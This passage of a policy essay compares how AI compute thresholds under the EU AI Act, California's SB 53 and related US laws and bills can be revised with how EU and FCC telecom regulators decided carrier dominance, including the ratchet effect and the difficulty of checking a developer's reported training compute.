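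LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note on the Commission's priorities for the year, which the news service MLex saw in February 2026. An act on enforcement procedure came first, and a review of the compute threshold was also a priority. Systemic-risk criteria had lower priority, although it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026. If the Commission postpones them, training compute will still decide most cases, even after a change to the threshold.

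Two months later there was still no commitment to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

Parliament and the Council could then have changed the threshold themselves. On 8 July they adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The package changed the article on delegated powers but not Article 51. On 2 August the Commission began enforcing the duties with a threshold that dates from 2023. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and there is no sign of an amending act.

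Bertuzzi describes the choice as one between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. There is a case for waiting, since companies that had just prepared for enforcement might not welcome a new threshold. But the duties already apply, so every month of delay brings in more companies that a higher threshold would exclude. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. That seems right for terms such as "safe", which developers still partly define for themselves, but the Commission can change the compute threshold.

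### California's annual recommendations

California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions but cannot make them. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires it to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update three terms. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced companies among them.

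These instructions give more guidance than the rest of the statute on which way the threshold should move. A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise as the leading developers' training runs grow. The department could also suggest letting companies leave the class. At present, a developer that has trained a single model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer however far it falls behind. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of covering companies at the frontier.

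The department must consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three criteria favour compute over capability tests, because developers can plan their compute in advance and cloud providers can help to verify it. None of the five directly addresses how well a definition predicts danger, though the EU recital addresses this for its thresholds. The department must also assess the scientific evidence, so it can still raise the point, but the list gives it more reason to adjust the compute threshold than to replace it.

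The California Department of Technology invited comments for its first report through an online form and said it would review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. It told contributors to leave out confidential information and warned that it might publish their answers under their names, so the form was a poor way to learn about unreleased models or the true size of recent training runs. In the state's register of required reports, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date every January and no report filed so far.

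The recommendations go to the legislature and have no legal force. A legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it, and the governor can veto it. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so recommendations made at the start of 2027 would probably not change the threshold before January 2028. The largest training runs could grow about fivefold in that year. If the legislature does nothing, the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds stay in place, and the department reports again the next January. Inflation would slightly lower the revenue threshold in real terms.

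### New York and Illinois

New York has already revised the definitions in its RAISE Act through a March 2026 statutory amendment, which brought the act's thresholds into line with California's. The amendment's speed shows that an ordinary statute need not take longer than a delegated act when the legislature and governor agree.

Illinois's SB 315 also sets its threshold at 10^26. The only sure way to change the number in New York or Illinois is a new statute, and neither legislature has to follow California. If California raised its threshold to 5 × 10^26 in 2028 and the others did not, a model at 2 × 10^26 would be exempt from California's rules but still covered by those of New York and Illinois. Its developer would still have to do most of the same paperwork.

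An outdated threshold may do less damage in these states than in Europe, because their laws mainly require publishing and reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory disclosure is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### A federal threshold that officials could adjust

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give an American regulator a power closer to the Commission's. It is part of a broader set of proposals called the Great American AI Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), drawing on the sponsors' summary, reports a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule as the technology changes. An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write the bill's main rules, presumably including any rule adjusting the threshold.

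Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version. Companies can challenge the rule in court, and Congress can overturn it by passing a resolution that the president signs. This procedure is more demanding than writing guidelines in Brussels, but the agency would not have to wait for Congress to agree to a new threshold.

The bill would also affect California. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that this fits the purposes of SB 53. Since both thresholds are 10^26, nothing would change at first. If the Commerce Department later raised the federal threshold, the Department of Technology would have to take that into account in its next annual report, but the state legislature would still decide whether to change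 California's. Congress could make this process irrelevant by overriding state AI laws, a question that Restrepo says has stalled federal policy for years.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | How it can change | Who can block a change |
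|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | Commission adopts a delegated act when it judges this necessary | Parliament or Council, within three months (six if extended) |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Department of Technology advises every year, then the legislature passes a bill | Legislature, by not acting; governor, by veto |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | New statute, as in March 2026 | Legislature or governor |
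| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | New statute | Legislature or governor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Federal rule, probably from the Commerce Department | Courts, or Congress by resolution |

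## How telecom regulators decide that a carrier is dominant

Regulators hold a proceeding to decide whether a telephone company is dominant, and the company, its competitors and the economists they hire dispute each step. No single number determines the outcome. National regulators in Europe follow a sequence set out in EU law: they define a market, assess whether any firm has significant market power (SMP) in it, choose duties for that firm and send the draft decision to the European Commission. In the United States, the FCC developed its method through its own orders and changed it several times. In both places, much of the dispute is about which other services count as competition, because a company can look dominant in a narrowly defined market but not in a broader one.

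### Defining the market

In a European review, regulators first look at what households and businesses buy, such as a broadband connection, and then at what competing sellers need in order to offer it, such as the use of another company's lines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on market analysis and the assessment of significant market power* (2018) advise regulators not to regulate this wholesale market if retail customers would have enough choice without that regulation. Otherwise, regulators have to decide which products belong to the wholesale market.

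Regulators usually define the market with a thought experiment. They imagine that one firm controls every line of a certain kind, and ask whether it could profitably raise its price by 5 to 10% and keep it there. If too many customers would switch to an alternative, the regulator adds that alternative to the market and repeats the test.

Suppose a line rents for €20 a month and costs its owner €12 to supply. An owner with 100 lines earns €800 a month above cost. If the owner raises the rent by 10%, each line earns €10 instead of €8, so the owner needs to keep 80 customers to earn the same amount. If 25 customers would switch to cable, the increase loses money and the regulator includes cable in the market. If only 10 would switch, the increase is profitable and the regulator leaves cable out.

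Nobody can run this experiment, so the parties argue about whether the answer is nearer 25 or 10. The incumbent has an interest in showing that customers switch easily to cable, mobile or other services. Competitors that rent its lines have the opposite interest. They can point to long contracts and the cost of new equipment, which the guidelines recognise as obstacles to switching, and they may add that the cable company doesn't rent out its network.

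A carrier's market share depends on which services the regulator counts as part of the market. Suppose the incumbent's copper and fibre lines serve 48% of homes and a cable company serves the other 52%. The incumbent's share is 48% if the market includes cable and 100% if it doesn't. The guidelines treat a share above 50%, held for some time, as evidence of dominance in itself except in unusual circumstances. Leaving cable out therefore nearly settles the result before the regulator has looked at anything else about the company.

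In 2024, Malta's regulator tried to establish that GO, the incumbent, was dominant. According to the European Commission, the country has two nationwide broadband networks: GO's, which uses fibre and copper, and Melita's, which uses cable. BEREC (2024), the body in which Europe's national telecom regulators work together, reports that the Maltese regulator left cable out of the wholesale market, found that GO had a very high share of what remained and concluded that it had significant market power (SMP). GO brought economists from the consultancy Oxera to the consultation, according to Oxera's *Wholesale physical and virtual infrastructure access in Malta*.

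The Commission raised four objections (Malta Communications Authority, 2024). One was that the regulator had wrongly excluded the cable lines Melita uses to supply its own customers. Another was that the finding against GO had no proper basis because it rested on that exclusion. In 2008, however, the regulator had counted cable along with other broadband technologies in a related wholesale market and found that no operator had significant market power, according to a later letter from the European Commission.

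The Commission has not always wanted regulators to count lines that a company uses only for itself. EUbusiness' *EU Telecoms* (2007), a guide to the first years of the procedure, describes an Austrian case about carrying calls between networks. The Austrian regulator counted operators that carried only their own calls, which reduced the share of Telekom Austria, the incumbent. The Commission blocked the draft because it did not believe those operators could sell the service to anyone else. The Austrian and Maltese decisions can be reconciled, since Melita's cable competed with GO for the same households, but a regulator could hardly have worked out the right answer in Malta from the Austrian case.

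A cable company may also prefer a narrow market if it expects a wide one to bring it under regulation. In an earlier Belgian review, a report paid for by the cable operator Telenet supported the regulator's market definition and warned against including cable. But in 2018 the Belgian regulators found that Telenet and two other cable operators had significant market power (SMP), as did the incumbent, Proximus (BIPT, 2018). They had put copper and fibre in one market and cable in another, and found a dominant company in each. The Commission allowed Belgium to regulate both kinds of network, although it did not allow Malta to regulate only one.

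Regulators also have to define the market's geographic boundaries. An incumbent may face three competitors in the capital and none in the mountains, and a national average describes neither place well. Romania's regulator once defined a single national broadband market, covering every technology and speed, and found no company with significant market power. According to BEREC (2026), the Commission commented at the time that competition needed more detailed analysis. By 2026, Romania had proposed to regulate again.

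### Testing for market power

After defining the market, the regulator assesses whether any firm in it has significant market power (SMP). A high market share matters but isn't decisive. The guidelines list many other factors, including barriers to entry, economies of scale, control of infrastructure that others can't easily duplicate, and customers large enough to bargain. An incumbent will stress its falling share and the new entrants in its market, while its competitors will stress its underground ducts, which are unlikely to be duplicated. Under the guidelines, a falling share may show growing competition but does not rule out SMP.

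Regulators misjudged dominance in two of the early vetoed cases that EUbusiness describes. Finland's regulator relied mainly on a company's market share of more than 60% and gave too little attention to developments that might have offset it. Germany's regulator treated each operator's network as a separate market, which gave every operator a 100% share, but found only Deutsche Telekom dominant. It reasoned that Deutsche Telekom was a big enough customer to keep the smaller networks in check, but the Commission did not accept that Deutsche Telekom could use its buying power this way.

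The regulator must also assess how the market would work without the duties it is considering, which the guidelines call the modified greenfield approach. If competitors survive only because the incumbent has to rent them its lines, their survival doesn't show that the duty is no longer needed. Finland's regulator made this mistake in another case, where it found no dominant company partly because existing rules were already controlling the market, and the Commission vetoed that draft as well. This step is probably the weakest part of any review, because nobody has observed the unregulated market. The regulator has to guess whether the incumbent would keep renting out its lines at fair prices, as it may promise, or stop doing so, as its competitors may claim.

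Markets with two strong companies are especially difficult for regulators. A regulator can find that the two hold SMP jointly, but it must show that each can see what the other is doing, that each would lose by abandoning their common approach, and that customers and outside competitors could not disrupt it. In *The functioning of the European Electronic Communications Code* (2026), the European Commission reports that it vetoed Czech attempts to regulate mobile networks on this basis in 2022 and 2023. A Dutch court annulled an earlier finding of joint SMP that the Commission had allowed. Because joint SMP is so hard to prove, a regulator worried about two companies has good reason to look for two markets, as Belgium's regulator did.

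### Duties, consultation and the veto

After finding that a firm has significant market power (SMP), the regulator chooses the firm's duties. In Malta, according to the law firm GVZH's page *Technology, Media & Telecommunications (TMT)*, the draft would have made GO open its ducts to competitors across the country and rent out capacity on its fibre lines in some areas. The incumbent will usually argue that such duties discourage it from investing, and its competitors that they can't invest until they have some customers, and both arguments can be true of the same network.

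Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), the regulator consults nationally, then sends its draft to the Commission, BEREC and regulators in other countries, which have one month to comment. If the Commission has serious doubts about the market definition or the SMP decision, it can delay the draft for two more months while BEREC gives an opinion. The Commission can then order the regulator to withdraw the draft. The regulator has six months to amend or drop it, and must consult and notify again if it amends it. This veto covers the market definition and the SMP decision but not the ordinary choice of duties, which gives the parties another reason to concentrate on the early steps.

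In Malta, the Commission announced its doubts about the regulator's draft plan to regulate GO in late January 2024 and vetoed it on 2 April, although BEREC had disagreed with the Commission (Malta Communications Authority, 2024). The regulator started again and submitted a new draft in 2025. In its final decision, *Analysis of the market for the provision of wholesale fixed access*, the Malta Communications Authority found that the market no longer needed regulation. The treatment of cable explains most of the change from the first draft. The Authority withdrew the duties it had placed on GO in 2013, with a two-year transition for competitors that were renting GO's lines.

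The Commission rarely vetoes a regulator's draft, but the threat of a veto has stopped more drafts than vetoes have. By October 2007 the Commission had received 724 notifications. It had vetoed drafts in seven cases, and regulators had withdrawn another 31 drafts to avoid a veto. Vetoes and withdrawals together made up about 5% of notifications.

The procedure may change soon. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would replace the current directive. Governments were still working through the text in June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Networks Act* (2026). Stecher's *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (2026) reports that, at the end of October, Parliament's lead negotiator had only recently proposed a report on the act. Telecompaper's *Altnets form DNA Europe lobby group to preserve wholesale network access* reports that smaller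 network operators have formed an alliance to defend regulated access.

### How the FCC freed AT&T's competitors

American law treated every carrier like AT&T, which had run nearly the whole telephone system. When MCI and others began selling long-distance calls in the 1970s, they had to file their prices with the government just as AT&T did.

In 1979 the FCC opened a proceeding known as Competitive Carrier. Its first order, in 1980, divided carriers into dominant and non-dominant ones, and classed AT&T and the local telephone companies as dominant. The FCC considered market share and whether a carrier controlled bottleneck facilities, meaning lines that competitors could not do without. MCI had neither a large share nor a bottleneck, so it counted as non-dominant.

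At first the FCC only made it easier for smaller carriers to file their prices. Over the next few years it exempted more and more of them from filing, and in 1985 it tried to forbid them from filing at all, but a federal appeals court blocked the ban. AT&T objected to the exemptions because it still had to publish its own prices in advance. MCI could see and undercut those prices, while offering large customers private deals. In 1989 AT&T filed a complaint against MCI, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *MCI v. AT&T*.

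The Supreme Court ruled for AT&T in 1994, by five votes to three. The Communications Act of 1934 required carriers to file their prices and allowed the FCC to "modify" the requirement. The majority held that this power covered only moderate changes, and that excusing companies with about 40% of the long-distance business was not moderate. The ruling came fifteen years after the FCC had begun this effort. The FCC could still sort carriers into two groups, but it could not excuse one group from filing prices, the law's central duty.

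The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the FCC a power it had lacked, called forbearance, to stop applying a rule to a carrier or service. The FCC must do so if the rule is not needed to keep prices fair or to protect consumers, and if dropping it serves the public interest. Carriers can petition for forbearance. The FCC used this power the same year to end price filing by non-dominant long-distance carriers, but lawsuits delayed the change until 2000.

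AI regulators face a similar question about their legal power to change thresholds. The European Commission has express power to change its compute threshold, so it is better placed than the FCC was before 1996. California's Department of Technology can only advise, which puts it in a weaker position.

### AT&T leaves the dominant class

AT&T asked the FCC in 1993 to reclassify it as non-dominant in long distance. It no longer controlled the local networks that most competitors depended on, because the government had broken the company up in 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994.

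AT&T's 55% share would still count against a company under today's European guidelines, but the FCC gave more weight to what would happen if AT&T raised its prices. Many households changed their long-distance company every year, and business customers bargained hard. The FCC also accepted that MCI and Sprint had enough spare capacity to take on about 15% of AT&T's traffic almost at once, and that within a year AT&T's largest competitors could carry most of AT&T's traffic with some further investment. A price increase would therefore have driven customers to those competitors.

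Opponents argued that AT&T could still set the price of particular services, and the FCC agreed that it could for a few small ones. But the FCC judged the long-distance business as a whole and reclassified the company as non-dominant in October 1995. Here too, the outcome depended partly on how broadly the regulator defined the market. AT&T also promised special rates for low-income and occasional callers for a limited time, which made the decision easier to defend.

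### From Omaha to Phoenix

The local telephone companies, which still owned the lines into people's homes, soon petitioned for similar relief under the forbearance power, from both dominant-carrier regulation and the duty to lease parts of their networks to competitors at low rates. If the FCC missed its deadline, a petition was granted by law. Three decisions between 2005 and 2010 show how much the outcome depended on the test the FCC chose.

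Qwest, the local incumbent in Omaha, Nebraska, faced a strong cable competitor, Cox. In 2005 the FCC lifted the requirement that Qwest lease lines and certain links to competitors in nine of its 24 local exchange areas. It chose the areas where Cox's network reached at least 75% of homes and businesses, so the decision depended mainly on how many customers Cox could serve rather than how many it had won. The FCC also predicted that Qwest would keep leasing to smaller competitors on reasonable terms, because it would rather earn something from its lines than lose the traffic to Cox.

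In 2006, Verizon asked for similar relief in six metropolitan areas, including New York and Boston. The FCC refused in December 2007, this time relying heavily on Verizon's market share, which was still too high. Verizon appealed, and in 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back. The court objected that the FCC had considered potential competition in earlier cases and had now made market share decisive without explaining the change. It didn't say that a market-share test was unlawful.

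The FCC explained itself the following year, when it rejected a petition from Qwest for Phoenix, Arizona. It dropped the coverage test and returned to a full analysis of market power, much as it had for AT&T. It defined separate product and geographic markets, examined shares and barriers to entry, and doubted that Qwest and Cox would compete on price if they were the only two networks. Mobile phones did not change the result, because the FCC saw too little evidence that they held down the price of fixed lines. Another federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2012.

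In a city where the cable company can reach 80% of homes but has won only 35% of customers, the regulator would probably free the incumbent under the Omaha test but not under the Verizon test. Under the Phoenix test, the decision would depend on evidence about prices, but the incumbent would find it hard to make its case.

These changes hurt both sides. Verizon waited nearly three years to learn that the FCC had not properly justified its refusal, and incumbents elsewhere could not tell what they would have to prove. In Omaha, the FCC had expected Qwest to offer reasonable terms, but it acknowledged in the Phoenix decision that Qwest had not done so. McLeodUSA, a competitor that depended on leased lines, had largely withdrawn from the city, and another, Integra, had dropped its plans to enter. The FCC refused to repeat the Omaha approach in Phoenix, but that did little for the Omaha customers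 who had lost a supplier.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

AT&T's motion and Qwest's petitions roughly resemble a developer's attempt to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. In each case, a firm asks to leave a class that brings extra duties, and the regulator needs facts that the firm holds, such as the number of lines it leases or the abilities of an unreleased model.

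Applying a compute threshold also requires a step like market definition, even though the threshold looks more objective than a finding of dominance. Someone must first decide which operations count and which versions make up a single model. The European Commission's choice to exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible training data can change whether a model exceeds the threshold, much as counting Melita's cable changed whether GO was found dominant. Developers who want to influence the threshold may find it easier to argue about these rules than about the number.

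Most differences between telecom dominance reviews and AI threshold reviews make the AI regulator's job harder. Dominance concerns prices and access, which leave records. The FCC could count the households that had changed carrier and measure the spare capacity on MCI's network. AI thresholds concern hazards, some of which have never occurred, so the regulator may have no record to examine.

Telecom regulators can also rely on other companies to challenge an incumbent's evidence. Companies that rent the incumbent's lines stand to lose their business if it escapes regulation, so they pay lawyers and economists to contest its claims. The new alliance of smaller network operators in Brussels exists for this purpose. In AI, the people whom an accident might harm are scattered and mostly don't know that they would be the ones harmed. A rival developer gains little from another company's safety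 tests and may want a higher threshold for itself. Academics and non-profit groups do take part, but they rarely have access to a developer's data or the money to match its experts. An AI regulator that waits for others to challenge a developer's evidence will therefore often hear only the developer's side.

Mistakes in AI regulation could also be much harder to undo than mistakes in telecom regulation. If a telecom regulator lifts a company's duties too early, customers may overpay for some years, but the regulator can restore the duties. Omaha shows that this doesn't fully repair the harm, because competitors that have left may not return. An AI developer can't recall a model's files once thousands of people have copied them, and changing the threshold wouldn't contain a pathogen that someone had already released.

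The European telecom guidelines warn against regulating new markets too soon, even where one firm leads, because early duties might distort competition that is still taking shape. That caution makes sense for prices, but for a severe hazard it would mean waiting for the harm that the rule is supposed to prevent. An AI regulator therefore has reason to impose light duties on weaker evidence. It also has reason to require stronger evidence before removing them, at least where the possible harm is irreversible. The argument for acting on weaker evidence doesn't extend to heavy duties, which can do lasting damage to small developers, just as they could to small carriers.

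AI also changes faster than telecom. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, calls telecom a "highly imperfect analogy" that is still useful. Lawrence notes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone networks have a major upgrade once or twice a decade. The FCC took two years to decide on AT&T's motion, and the long-distance business was still recognisable at the end. If a regulator took that long over a similar request from an AI developer, the model might be obsolete before the decision.

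### What telecom regulators advise for AI

Reed Hundt chaired the FCC when Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In a chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), edited by Mark Jamison, Hundt proposes an Artificial Intelligence Commission, a bipartisan expert agency modelled partly on the FCC of the 1990s. It would deal with dangers such as engineered viruses and the loss of human control, as well as with jobs and competition. Hundt values procedure as much as expertise. The FCC had to publish its proposals, consider comments, give written reasons and face court review, which Hundt thinks reduced mistakes.

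Tom Wheeler, a later FCC chairman, also wants an expert agency but would give it a different first task. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he argues that technology moves too fast for lawmakers to define, so they should regulate how powerful companies behave. The agency would first make companies offer essential inputs, such as computing power and access to models, on fair terms. Safety checks and audits would follow, because in his view nobody can audit a system they can't see or test.

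Wheeler's advice counts against a fixed compute threshold, because technical definitions like this become outdated. But a regulator following it would still have to draw a line by deciding which companies control an essential input. That would require a dominance review, with the same kinds of arguments that telecom regulators faced over cable and mobile phones. The review might also fail to identify the right developers for safety rules, since a small company with no market power can train a dangerous model.

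Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, are more doubtful about intervention. Both worked at the FCC in the years after the 1996 Act. They think it was right to make telephone companies connect each other's calls and let customers keep their numbers, because the benefits clearly exceeded the costs, but they think the leasing rules mostly failed. Those rules weakened the incentive to build new networks and led to years of litigation, in which courts repeatedly found that the FCC had not justified them. Regulators should therefore compare costs and benefits one market at a time.

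Hundt considers the same rules necessary to give competitors a chance. Jamison and Adam Thierer, another contributor to the 2026 volume, side with Nuechterlein and Shelanski on leasing but go further. Jamison warns that an AI agency would write rules that freeze a changing industry. This dispute applies only partly to AI safety. Leasing rules forced incumbents to help their competitors at prices that officials had to work out, while a duty to test a model or report an accident involves no such help or pricing. The worry about freezing an industry applies more directly, since a compute threshold written in 2023 still determines who has duties in 2026.

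According to Jamison, all the contributors to the volume accept that the categories in the 1996 Act quickly went out of date. Nuechterlein and Shelanski add that the incumbents eventually lost their customers to mobile and cable companies that had built their own networks, and hardly any to competitors that leased lines. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% in 1996 to about 25%. Regulators spent much of that time arguing about whether to count cable and mobile phones as part of the market.

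## What the regulator does not know

Most of the evidence in a dominance review comes from the companies that could lose from it. Qwest knew better than the FCC what it would charge for a leased line in Omaha once it could set its own prices. Similarly, an AI developer knows how its model did in tests that nobody else has seen. Regular revision makes such information harder to get, because a company must consider how the regulator will use its answers in the next review.

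### The ratchet effect

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out much of the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. Suppose a telephone line costs a company either €10 or €14 a month to supply, and only the company knows which. A regulator who wants the line supplied in either case has to allow a price of €14. If the true cost is €10, the company earns an extra €4 a month because the regulator can't tell. Economists call this extra profit an information rent.

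The regulator can shrink the rent by letting the company choose between a fixed price, which lets it keep whatever it saves, and a scheme that pays back most of its actual costs. A low-cost company will take the fixed price as long as it earns a little more that way, so the regulator can learn from the choice whether the company's costs are low.

That works well once. If the regulator will rewrite the terms next year, a company that reveals low costs now can expect a lower price later, so it may prefer to look expensive. This is the ratchet effect: good performance tightens the next target, and firms hold back to avoid it. (Students of the Soviet economy noticed it in factories, where a manager who beat the plan got a bigger plan the following year.)

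Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a line, which is also what the line costs. Reorganising its repair crews would cut that cost to $17 a month, for a one-time expense of $5 per line. If the regulator leaves the price alone for five months, the company saves $15 and ends up $10 ahead. If the regulator resets the price to match costs after one month, the company saves $3 and ends up $2 behind. A company that expects the early reset therefore leaves its crews as they are. It continues to report, truthfully, a cost of $20, and the regulator never finds out that $17 was possible.

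Until the end of 1990, the FCC let local telephone companies charge their costs plus a set profit. Critics objected that this removed the incentive to cut costs, according to the FCC's *Special Access for Price Cap Local Exchange Carriers* (2012). In 1991 the FCC moved the largest companies to price caps, so the limits on their prices no longer depended on each company's own accounts. When it later tried to decide where it could lift those caps, it found that it knew very little about the market.

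### A simple test for competition

Special access lines run directly between two points, such as a bank's head office and its data centre, without passing through the switches that handle ordinary calls. Businesses and government agencies use them, and mobile and long-distance companies also rent them from the incumbent for the last stretch into a customer's building. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, put the largest incumbents' revenue from these lines at about $16 billion in 2005.

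In 1999 the FCC decided to deregulate prices wherever competition was strong enough. Checking building by building would have been expensive, so it chose a proxy that anyone could verify: whether competitors had installed their own equipment in the incumbent's exchanges. A competitor can't easily recover that investment, so the FCC expected it to stay. It also expected the competitor to extend its network to more customers if the incumbent raised prices.

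The FCC applied the test to whole metropolitan areas and set two levels of relief. For each, competitors had to have equipment in a certain share of the incumbent's exchanges, or in exchanges that brought in a certain share of its revenue.

| Relief | Lines into customers' buildings | Lines between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial: the incumbent may offer discounts by contract but must keep the capped price available | 50% of exchanges or 65% of revenue | 15% of exchanges or 30% of revenue |
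| Full: the incumbent may raise or lower its list prices | 65% of exchanges or 85% of revenue | 50% of exchanges or 65% of revenue |

According to GAO, every application used the revenue version. Suppose an incumbent had 20 exchanges in an area, and six of them, all in the city centre, brought in 85% of its revenue. One competitor with equipment in each of those six would have been enough to free prices around all 20. The areas could be very large. The Pensacola, Florida, metropolitan area includes both the city, with about 100 businesses per square mile, and Jay, a farming town some 50 miles away with about one business for every three square miles.

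The FCC had considered smaller areas and decided they weren't worth the extra work. A federal appeals court accepted its reasoning in 2001, the year the FCC granted the first approvals. By 2006 the four largest incumbents had some pricing freedom in 215 of the country's 369 metropolitan areas, and full freedom for every kind of line in 112.

### Ten years of voluntary requests

In October 2002, AT&T, then a long-distance company and one of the biggest buyers of special access, asked the FCC to withdraw the rules. It said the incumbents had earned returns of 21 to 49% on these lines in 2001, and that their prices had stayed flat or risen in every area with pricing freedom. The incumbents replied that AT&T had taken its figures from accounts that were never designed for judging prices, and that revenue per line had fallen.

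The FCC opened an inquiry in January 2005 and refused to suspend the rules in the meantime. It asked for price indices that would let it compare areas with different levels of regulation, but it did not require incumbents to supply them. None did. They sent overall revenue averages instead, which could not be used to make that comparison.

Later that year the FCC also lost its best-informed critics, when SBC, an incumbent, bought AT&T and took its name, and Verizon merged with MCI, the other very large buyer of special access. By 2009 the new AT&T was telling the FCC that its own special access prices were still too heavily regulated.

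In 2006, GAO found competitors' networks in fewer than 6% of the buildings that needed at least a DS-1, a line carrying about 1.5 megabits per second. It found them in around 15% of the buildings that needed a DS-3, which is about 30 times faster. Areas with full pricing freedom generally had a smaller share of buildings with a competitor than areas with partial freedom, the opposite of what we would expect if the proxy had worked.

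The evidence on prices was less clear. GAO compared 27 areas where incumbents had full pricing freedom with 29 where they had partial freedom. After the FCC relaxed the rules, average revenue per line into customers' buildings fell by about 17% in the partly freed areas but only 5 or 6% in the fully freed ones. By 2005, it was 4% higher for DS-1 lines and 24% higher for DS-3 lines in the fully freed areas than in the partly freed ones. But GAO found no significant difference between the fully freed areas and those still fully under the caps, though it thought its figure for the capped areas was somewhat too high. It had no data on costs, and the FCC had always expected some prices to rise where the caps had held them below cost. GAO's revenue figures also came from the incumbents, and it couldn't check them independently.

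GAO's strongest criticism was that the FCC couldn't tell whether its policy was working. The FCC reviewed each area only once, when the incumbent applied, even if the competitor it had relied on later went bankrupt or sold itself to the incumbent. In some areas, competitors had since removed equipment from the exchanges. The FCC did not dispute GAO's facts but rejected its advice to collect more data, saying this would be costly and burdensome.

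### Compulsory data, and a new proxy

The FCC made further voluntary data requests in 2010 and 2011. In August 2012, by three votes to two, it stopped granting new pricing freedom under the 1999 rules, which it called a "poor proxy" for competition. It thought the rules had probably caused too much regulation in some places and too little in others. The areas that already had pricing freedom kept it.

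Ajit Pai, one of the two dissenters, suggested that competitors might have stayed out because the caps had kept prices too low to justify the investment. A building without competitors could therefore be a sign of overcharging or undercharging, and only detailed data on prices and costs could show which. The majority accepted that it didn't yet know enough to write a replacement, but hoped to finish one in 2013.

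In December 2012 the FCC finally ordered companies to supply data. The White House budget office had to approve the questions first under federal law, and it asked for changes. The last companies filed in February 2015, and their revenue figures were for 2013.

The FCC's *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017) set out the new rules that April, after Pai had become chairman. The data showed that competitors had earned $23 billion of the $45 billion that businesses spent on dedicated data lines in 2013, and the FCC concluded that competition was strong. It lifted price regulation from most services. For the older DS-1 and DS-3 lines into buildings, it created a new market test, applied county by county, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The FCC Adopts New Framework For Business Data Services Regulation* (2017).

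The new test also rested on the FCC's prediction that a competitor with a network within half a mile would generally hold prices down, because it could extend its lines over the next few years. A nearby network was much better evidence of competition than equipment in an exchange, but the reasoning was similar, and some competitors had told GAO that they wouldn't connect a building with demand for fewer than three or four DS-1s. The FCC conceded that no ideal dataset existed. Better data also hadn't settled the matter, since in 2016 a different FCC majority had used the same data to propose regulating prices in uncompetitive areas whatever the technology.

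In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the market test but struck down the deregulation of lines between exchanges. According to Justia's *Citizens Telecommunications Company of Minnesota v. FCC* (2018), the FCC hadn't given competitors proper notice of that part. The FCC proposed to adopt the same rule again. In USTelecom's *Response of ILEC Intervenors in Support of FCC Motion to Stay* (2018), the incumbents asked the court to leave the deregulation in force in the meantime.

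The FCC took over 14 years to get from AT&T's petition to a replacement rule. Collecting the data took just over two of those years, and analysing them took about as long again. The FCC spent most of the other ten on requests that companies could ignore. The incumbents had little reason to help, since they kept their pricing freedom as long as nobody could prove the proxy wrong.

Even a two-year delay would be serious in AI. The FCC needed 26 months to collect its data, and at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs become about 33 times bigger in that time.

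### Checking a compute figure

A regulator can establish a model's training compute more easily than it can establish how competitive a market is, because the developer has already counted the compute. Besides requiring notification at 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models, including smaller ones, to record training compute in their technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request.

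California gets much less information, because the reports that SB 53 requires on new models don't have to include the compute used. In practice, developers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the arrangement Bommasani and colleagues had warned about.

Outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's method based on test scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that Epoch put at 6 × 10^25 operations might really have used 2.7 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26. Only the higher figure would make it a frontier model in California. Estimates like this can show that a threshold is drifting, since the errors partly cancel out over many models, but they can't prove that a particular developer near the threshold has crossed it.

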